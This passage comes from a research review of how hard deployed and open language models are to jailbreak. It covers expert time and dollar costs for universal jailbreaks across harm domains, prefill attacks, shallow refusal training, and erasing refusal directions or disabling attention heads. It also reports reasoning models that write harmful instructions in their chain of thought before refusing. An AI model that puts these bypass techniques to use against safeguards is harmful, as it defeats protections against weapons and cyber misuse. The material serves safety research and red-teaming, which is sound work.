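Maple and colleagues also propose a measure of how untypical the best result is, (best − mean) / best. For the encoding attack on Mistral 7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 16%, so the measure is (81 − 16) / 81, or 0.80. Its value depends heavily on how many poor settings the testers include.

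The number of requests broken with the best single setting understates how many an attacker can break by trying every setting. But trying every setting also takes more attempts, and repeating the best setting that many times might have broken some of the same requests. Without that comparison, the higher total doesn't show that different settings exploit different weaknesses.

### The minimum a study should report

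Nguyen, Chouldechova, Maple and their colleagues each recommend fuller reporting. For an effort curve to bear on the depth of safety training, a study should report at least the following:

- the result of every attempt on every request, in order, including some attempts after the first flagged response;
- the number of attempts on each unbroken request, and the rule that decided when to stop;
- the judge's error rates on the study's own responses, for each model and attack, with human checks of flags from late in the runs, where false alarms do the most damage;
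- the calls to the target, attacker model and judge, and the temperature;
- a curve for the unchanged requests with the same settings and number of responses;
- the requests that each setting of the attack broke, and not only the best setting's total;
- the full text of the flagged responses and the limit on their length, so that others can see whether the model refused first and how far into the harmful answer it went.

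## Expert time and money spent against deployed systems

Official testers rarely publish the attempt-by-attempt records needed to plot an effort curve. They usually report how long a skilled person took to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful answers across a class of requests, such as those about biological weapons. A best-of-N attack has to succeed separately on every request, but someone who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it on other requests in that class with little extra work.

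### The 40-fold difference

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two of these systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, took 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, and AISI puts the difference in effort at about 40-fold.

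The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. One search on each of two systems is weak evidence for that claim. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in each additional minute of work, search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Real search times may be more regular than this, which would narrow the interval, but we can't tell from one search per system.

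The 10-minute figure also depends on what others had published. Without the public attack, the first system might have taken hours too, and if someone published the second attack, the next person might need only minutes. Anthropic allows for this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use.

Hours of expert time also can't be converted into a number of attempts, because one hour can include a handful or thousands. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for a lethal mixture.

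### Differences between domains and providers

Xander Davies, who leads that red team, reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric".

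General ability cannot explain the 30-fold difference between domains, because the model was the same. It also explains little of the difference between models. In a public attack competition, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' effort and investment, including extra training and separate classifiers.

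That explanation doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from refusal training. AISI says the progress followed new safety training, real-time monitoring and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It suggests that biology is better protected because some monitoring models detect only one kind of misuse, and because companies can more strictly block categories with few legitimate uses. A model with no extra refusal training on biology could therefore take much longer to jailbreak in that domain.

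### What else stands in the attacker's way

Anthropic's deployed Fable 5 system has safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages of protection against cyber misuse. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, so a tester may be reading another model's response. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers, SecurityWeek reported.

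A filter alone can produce a 40-fold difference. Suppose it lets through only one in 40 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, independently each time. The attacker then needs 40 times as many attempts on average, although the model has not changed. Refusal training that made each attempt 40 times less likely to succeed would have the same effect, so the total search time would not distinguish the two.

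Some systems also treat accounts differently, and companies can ban users they judge malicious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. If failed attacks raise an account's risk rating, later attempts face a stricter model. The hazard would then fall even on a single request, and even if the attacker still had good ideas.

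### Turning success rates into dollars

The research organisation FAR.AI estimates effort in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. No candidate adapted to the target's replies. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains.

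The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries candidates in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests, stopping at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V/W) × R.

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first test, V is the number of candidates, and W is the sum of their estimated chances of passing both tests. R, which is at least 1, raises the cost when most of the successful candidates are variations on one idea.

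For example, suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 passes both. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries about 50 candidates, for a total of 875 attempts and $175. If R is 2, the estimate doubles to $350.

When no universal jailbreak turns up, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to 3, which gives a lower bound of $14,200. They use the same reasoning that gives a 0.3% limit for a request after 1,000 failed attempts, but count candidate attacks instead of attempts.

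Experts found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. The table shows what experts spent to find one for each of two other systems, along with the share of plain requests that the service blocked before the model wrote anything.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
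| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Biology was the only domain in which either service blocked most plain requests in advance, and the only one without a universal jailbreak. This suggests that filters accounted for much of the resistance to jailbreaks in biology, although the models may also have had more refusal training on the subject.

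Gemini's results in the other four domains are more informative about the model itself. The service blocked almost none of those 288 plain requests before the model answered, and only one received a harmful answer in ten tries. Yet a universal jailbreak cost only a few hundred dollars. Unless another filter removed harmful answers to the plain requests, the model reliably refused plain wordings but often failed to refuse disguised ones, which is a gap in coverage. For Fable 5, the service blocked every plain request before the model answered, so that test doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

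The dollar figures are more useful for ranking systems than as prices. An attacker who skipped the first test would pay about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini instead of $581, but the ranking stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried. The expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain far more often than the random ones, at 77% compared with 6.3% on Grok and 46% compared with 1.8% on Gemini. The $14,200 bound therefore applies to someone drawing at random from the same pool of static attacks, with the testing tools already built. An expert might spend less, or succeed with an adaptive attack outside the pool.

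Judge errors affect this measure differently from a curve of first breaks. The automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts in a human-labelled sample, far too few to produce the 54 successes out of 72 needed to count as a universal jailbreak. But it missed 23.6% of the real successes. A method that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average, just below the threshold, so the count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low.

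### Hours spent on 2026 systems

Most of the 2026 figures given in hours concern cyber misuse. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

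The time needed to jailbreak Fable 5 depended on what counted as success. According to AISI's interim findings, which Anthropic quotes, the red team had a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get complete attacks before the model's release. AISI warns that these times are not comparable with those from its other tests, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

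Other testers spent much longer without finding a universal jailbreak:

| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One working attack on a Firefox vulnerability |
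| Fable 5.1's | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete attack using Fable 5.1 alone |

The 1,000 hours in the bug bounty should not count for more than AISI's few hours. Participants had to complete whole tasks, could not automate their attacks through the programming interface, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. They also probably varied widely in skill. Attackers differ in their chances of success, just as requests do, so one group's many hours of failure are a poor guide to how long a stronger team would need.

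Some attacks on Fable 5.1 used only permitted requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, the testers split the task into smaller defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten sessions led to a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Deeper refusal training would not necessarily prevent this, because each request was acceptable by itself.

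### How a test could separate the layers

To measure how much search time refusal training adds, testers would need to attack four versions of the same model, with and without that training and with and without the surrounding filters. Comparing the two unfiltered versions would show how much time the training adds by itself, and comparing the two filtered versions would show how much it adds to a deployed system.

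Each version would need its own group of similarly skilled experts, because someone who had jailbroken one could reuse the attack on the next. The requests, time limits and definition of success would have to be the same for every version. If experts who had not yet succeeded were equally likely to succeed in each hour of searching, ten successful searches per version would establish the ratio between two versions' average times to jailbreak to within a factor of about 2.5. The company would have to leave its safeguards unchanged during the test and record which layer stopped each attempt. Usually, only the developer can provide such access. Anyone can remove the filters from an open-weight model, but attackers can also train away its refusals, so fast attacks on these models may reflect poor durability rather than poor coverage.

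Published comparisons cover parts of this design. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, and Anthropic tested it without the extra classifiers. It gave harmless responses to 97.1% of plain harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5 with its classifiers. The classifiers made no measurable difference on this broad set, probably because they target only a few domains. Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse without its production safeguards, at 94.7%, but Anthropic found the complete system about as resistant to an automated cyber attacker as Fable 5. These two tests covered different kinds of request, and many of Fable 5.1's failures concerned illegal drugs.

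OpenAI reports that, on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, after new training to make Astra's refusals more robust. Sol's safety improvements had come largely from classifiers and other protections around the model. Timm and colleagues nevertheless found no universal jailbreak on Sol. The two evaluations used different prompts, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, but a system can evidently withstand 1,500 candidate attacks even when the model inside it often fails to refuse. The rise from 59% to 91.5% is better evidence about refusal training, specifically its coverage, than any of the hours or dollar figures.

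## How far into a response refusal training reaches

Search times and refusal rates reveal little about what a model does once it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues studied this directly and proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Their evidence comes from small, older models, chiefly 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma (2024), but other researchers have since run similar tests on newer models.

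### What training changes at each token

To find where training had its effect, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base model, the version that has had only pretraining. They took the 330 harmful requests in a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Both models then read the same answers. At every position k, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token, using a measure called the KL divergence:

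Σᵥ π_trained(v | x, y_<k) · log [π_trained(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)].

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the trained model gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Suppose a harmful answer begins with the three tokens "Here is how", and at each position the model can produce only the next token of the answer or a token that begins a refusal.

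| Position | Next word of the answer | Its probability, base model | Its probability, trained model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Here | 90% | 1% | 2.22 |
| 2 | is | 97% | 80% | 0.23 |
| 3 | how | 99% | 98% | 0.004 |

With natural logarithms, the first figure is 0.01 · log(0.01/0.90) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.10). The trained model would write all three words by itself only 0.8% of the time. But if someone supplied "Here", it would add the other two words 78% of the time.

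Qi and colleagues describe an extreme version of this case, in which training cuts the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain to follow if that token is supplied. The probability of the whole harmful answer would then be zero, and the model would appear perfectly safe in a test that only sent prompts.

In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

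A divergence of 0.5 is not negligible, since it is about twice the figure for the second token in the example, but it is hard to say which changes it reflects. Qi and colleagues point out that the measure does not show whether a change made the model safer or less safe. It also picks up everything else that training changed, including tone and layout. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model still preferred more strongly than the trained one did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

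### Giving an untrained model a refusal phrase

Changing only the opening of a response can make a model look safe. On HEx-PHI, the trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the trained Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with phrases like these, let the models continue, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the results were harmful.

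| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest refusal phrase to start their answers, the base models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the safety-trained models did without one (0% and 2.1% of the time). In the text a base model learns from, people who begin by declining seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its measured effect by making a few stock refusal openings very likely.

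That experiment shows that the shortcut would work, and the divergence measurements are the evidence that training used it. The shortcut may be less available to newer models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI trains to give safe partial answers, because those answers don't share a standard opening.

### Starting the harmful answer

If refusal depends on how a response opens, someone who writes the opening for the model should be able to prevent a refusal. Qi and colleagues prefilled the first few tokens of harmful answers and let Llama-2-7B-Chat complete them.

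| Tokens prefilled | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% |
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Nearly three quarters of the rise came with the first five tokens, and going from 20 tokens to 40 added less than one percentage point. That fits the hypothesis well. But 43% of the responses that started from 40 tokens of a harmful answer were still not harmful. The model may have drifted into something harmless in some of these and broken off to refuse in others. Any such refusals would mean that training had some effect further into the response.

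Most newer models did no better. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% on several open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, resisted short prefills better, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Bach and colleagues measured attack success rates of 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 96% on Qwen3 8B. They measured only 23% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, less than half of what Qi and colleagues found with 40 tokens, so these rates depend heavily on the requests, the prefilled text and the judge.

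The largest study of prefilling, FAR.AI's *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), tested 50 models from six developers on 179 harmful requests. It tried each request 115 times, using five versions of each of 23 kinds of opening. Of six large models that were recent at the time, five complied at least once with nearly every request, and the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking, did so for 75%. Within a family, larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

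As a baseline, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with no prefilled text. Most of the large models resisted fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of the requests, so prefilling could raise its rate by at most 17 percentage points.

The content of the opening also made a large difference. Averaged over the six large models, a generic agreement to help succeeded on about 20% of requests, counting the best of five versions, and the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74%. If a model could refuse only in its first few tokens, any opening that took up those tokens should have worked about equally well. Evidently, the models could often still refuse after appearing to agree. Most of them had some additional opportunity to do so because the researchers placed the opening in their preliminary reasoning rather than in their answers.

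### Two explanations of the cause

Qi and colleagues partly attribute the problem to the training examples. In two later papers, researchers look for the cause in how training distributes its corrections across a response. For each token of a target response, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each model parameter that would make the token more likely. When a token's gradient is small, training on that token barely changes the model.

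Bach and colleagues argue that gradients are weaker on later tokens than on early ones, so training ends before the model has fully learned what to produce late in a response. They call this "incomplete learning" and give two reasons for it. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive corrections from many parts of the response. The argument assumes only that training adds up a separate loss for each token, and Bach and colleagues apply it equally to supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning. If they are right, the later part of a response will keep the base model's harmless habits as well as its harmful ones.

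The first reason is doubtful. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the prediction at position 100 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at position 1. A longer context does not by itself make the correction smaller.

Bach and colleagues support their account by counting "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. They count these among the 100 tokens with the largest differences between the models at each position. In harmful contexts they report about 45 at the start of a response and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They read the high early count as a sign that training was working against the base model's preferences, and the later count as a sign that training had left those preferences in place. They therefore take the same measure as evidence of a strong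 training effect early in a response and a weak one later. Because each model's probabilities must add up to 100%, the base model will favour some tokens whenever the two models differ at all.

Their other experiment is more informative. While Llama 3.1 8B was writing, they found each token that the base model scored higher than the safety-trained model did, and lowered its score in proportion to the gap. With four prefilled tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. Because the method exaggerates the difference training had already made, this result suggests that training had pushed the model in a safe direction beyond the first few tokens, but too weakly to change what it wrote. The result does not establish that weakening gradients were the reason the push was too weak.

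Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different cause and prove a theorem about it. They start from language models' tendency to continue a text the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model always gives the next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε.

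Supervised training changes a model little on tokens it already expects. The loss for a target token with probability p is −log p, and the gradient with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, and a later word, once the refusal is under way, 95%. The gradients are −0.98 and −0.05, so the first word's is about 20 times as large. Training therefore mainly makes the opening more likely, since the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started.

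The theorem extends this from one update to many. It states that the model's predictions at late positions stay close to the base model's throughout training, under these conditions:

- the base model is almost certain of every late token, in harmful answers as well as refusals;
- certain derivatives of the model's outputs and of the loss stay below fixed limits;
- the training steps are small enough, given how many there are;
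- the training is supervised or uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

Together, the limits on the loss gradient and the step size restrict how far training can move the model's parameters in total, so the theorem doesn't cover longer or more forceful training. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, although Qi and colleagues' point that reward models seldom see harmful continuations partly addresses that case.

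The first condition does not hold literally. Lyu and colleagues found that in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for open-ended text, where many words could express the same thing, and treat it as support for a softer version of the assumption. But a token with a probability of 0.5 still has a gradient of −0.5, about half the largest possible value. An average of 0.5 might also combine many near-certain tokens with a few very uncertain ones, from which the model would still learn a good deal. "Weaker signal" therefore describes the later positions in these models better than "almost no signal".

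Lyu and colleagues also applied the idea of consistency to responses that begin safely. If a model tends to continue whatever came just before, a harmful passage inserted many tokens into a refusal should redirect the response. They tested this prediction on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained further on ordinary refusals.

| Length of harmful passage | Placed at the start | Placed at a random point in a refusal |
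|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% harmful | 76.6% harmful |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The model was no safer once it had begun to refuse. The rates were similar on Gemma 2 9B, and even ten-token passages often succeeded.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found further support in a small base model, which had never had safety training. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens as they write. When Kwon prevented the early part of a response from drawing on the prefilled words, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. Because the base model had no refusal training, much of the prefilled words' effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text. Kwon also found a smaller effect that was specific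 to safety-trained models.

Both explanations predict that the safety-trained model will resemble the base model at late positions, so the divergence measurements cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions would differ if the training examples contained a surprising turn late in a response. Lyu and colleagues' explanation predicts a large gradient there, because the base model assigns the turn a low probability, whereas Bach and colleagues' explanation predicts a weak gradient at any late position.

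The available evidence favours the explanation based on how improbable the model rates a token over the one based on the token's position. Qi and colleagues found that only 256 examples of harmful answers that switch to a refusal partway through were enough to teach Llama 2 to break off harmful answers. When they trained the same model on harmful answers, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model had given refusals the highest probability and the harmful text was therefore most improbable.

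The training schedule also affects how far refusal training reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the examples in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses at positions 20 to 100. Average suppression over three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, so training can evidently affect late positions more than standard DPO does.

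### Recognition of harm lasts longer than refusal

A model that continues a harmful answer might no longer recognize that the content is harmful, or it might recognize the harm but not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* provides the best evidence for the second possibility.

Chat models read a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing whose turn is beginning. The marker that opens the model's turn comes just before every response, so refusal training always takes effect right after it. The researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of harmful answers. To get long enough answers, they trained a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They prefilled other models with the first part of these answers, added the marker and let each model write up to 20 more tokens.

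With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time at that depth without the marker, and 79% to 94% of the time with it on four benchmarks. A company could insert the marker at intervals as a safeguard while a model writes.

The result is consistent with the shallow-alignment hypothesis. After the marker, the model is again at the position where it learned to refuse, and its context now contains the harmful text as well as the request. The hypothesis's "first few tokens" should therefore be counted from the marker, however much text came before it. A refusal after the marker doesn't show that the model would have stopped without it, and the low refusal rates without the marker suggest that it usually wouldn't have.

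The researchers also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the models' internal activity at the inserted marker. It distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested. Probes trained on the activity at the last word the model had written were consistently less accurate. The inserted marker restored refusals less reliably in a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. That model often failed to refuse even though the probe could still detect nearly all of the harmful answers from its internal activity.

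A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use when it writes, so Kwon tested whether the internal signal for harm affects refusals in small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B, prefilling the response with a short affirmative opening cut refusals from 100 out of 100 requests to 3. The opening could not change the model's internal representation of the request, because the model computes that before it reaches the prefilled words. Kwon then added the signal for harm at the positions of the response. The model again refused 48% of the requests, compared with 14% when Kwon added a random signal of equal strength. The signal can therefore cause refusals, though it did so for only about half of the requests.

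The effect of the added signal depended heavily on its position. Kwon tested a stretch of roughly 20 tokens, consisting of the prefilled opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal to the first half restored refusals on 42% of requests, as many as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to the first token alone restored 9%. Refusal in this model seems to depend on about the first ten tokens, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that most of the damage occurs within five to ten tokens.

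The two studies appear to disagree about when harm first becomes detectable inside a model. Kwon's probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly before the response began. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, harmful and harmless conversations looked much alike at that point and became easier to tell apart as the response went on. The likely reason is that Kwon used blunt requests from AdvBench, while *Any-Depth Alignment* drew on a collection that includes disguised ones. A disguised request may become detectable as harmful only partway through the answer, after the point where refusal training has most of its effect.

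### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before their answer. For them, "the first tokens" could mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens apart. In principle, the model can detect a problem and change its response at many points in the reasoning.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four open models seldom used those chances. They trained a probe on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

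An outcome can be predictable before it is fixed, so Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and sampled several endings from the same point. They scored the disagreement between endings as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refused. The score is 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a split of 95 to 5. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average score was already below 0.2 for every model.

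In 15% to 34% of the samples, the reasoning appeared to weigh up the request, moving from a sentence that leaned towards refusing to one that leaned towards helping, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these reversals had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a model's reasoning influences whether it refuses. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains. Among prompts whose outcome depended on the chain, the chain's first sentence often determined whether a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 would refuse. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs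 each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

These findings are compatible because Yamaguchi and colleagues picked out the prompts on which reasoning made the most difference, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts. For most requests, the outcome seems largely settled before or soon after the reasoning starts, and for a minority the reasoning decides it. Both studies used open models of at most about 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may reason more.

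Some reasoning models fail at the end of the chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate at each token how strongly a model's internal state pointed towards refusal. In models with poor safety records, the estimate rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop.

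The probe was trained on ordinary refusals and chat, so its readings may be unreliable in the middle of a chain of thought. But Yin and colleagues also identified a small set of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that seemed to suppress refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. These models had detected the harm but failed to act on it when they answered.

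Refusal training can also reach further into a model's reasoning than into its answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS 120B, the attack succeeded at least once in 115 tries for only 25% of requests. The model usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, the attack succeeded for at least 99% of requests. OpenAI had trained this family of models to reason about its safety policies before answering, and the models' refusals seem to depend on that reasoning.

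Several of the other models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in their answers. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successful attacks, since anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning. Users of a service that showed only the answer would have seen a refusal.

The effect of safety training is also concentrated in a model trained to assess each request before deciding how to respond, but in a different place. *ShallowDefend* (2026) measured the KL divergence between versions of such a model with and without safety training. The divergence was spread over the written assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision, and then fell to nearly zero.

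## Whether refusals confined to the first words explain quick breaks

The suggestion by Qi and colleagues that repeated attempts exploit short reach rests on three premises, which lead to a conclusion:

1. Whether a model refuses depends on the first few tokens of its response.
2. Random variation, in the prompt or in the sampling, sometimes changes those tokens.
3. Once the response has begun to comply, nothing later stops it.
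4. So an attacker who makes enough attempts will succeed.

Even if refusals are confined to the first words, the number of attempts needed depends on how often responses open by complying. An attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of a break if one response in 1,000 opens that way, but only about three if one in five does. Refusals could be equally shallow in both cases, so shallowness cannot by itself explain why one request succeeds at once while another is still refused after 10,000 attempts on the same model. Something else must make compliant openings common for some requests and rare for others.

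### The decision forms before the first word

At each token of a prompt, a language model computes thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these points for harmful requests and for harmless ones, just after the end of the request. The difference between the two averages gave them a "refusal direction". In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

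A jailbreak can weaken this signal before the model writes anything. Arditi and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix that defeats refusals, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal signal was strong for the unchanged requests and for those with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The experiment covered one model and one suffix, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar fall for other jailbreak prompts.

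The first premise therefore needs amending. The opening words matter, but they largely carry out a decision that the model has reached while reading.

Arditi and colleagues say that the simplicity of a single refusal direction raises concerns about robustness. But erasing the direction requires access to the model's internals, so the weakness is closest to a lack of durability. They also erased the direction at every token, so the experiment does not show that refusal acts only at the start.

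Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Erasing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated them but left roughly 30% to 50% of several other kinds.

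Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated a model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied both signals as Llama 3.1 8B read successful jailbreak prompts. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, prompts from an iterative attack suppressed only the harm signal, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. The iterative attack does not fit well with the idea that jailbreaks work by switching off refusal in advance, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024)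 found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most models, but the types that lowered it most did not have the highest success rates.

### What random variation changes

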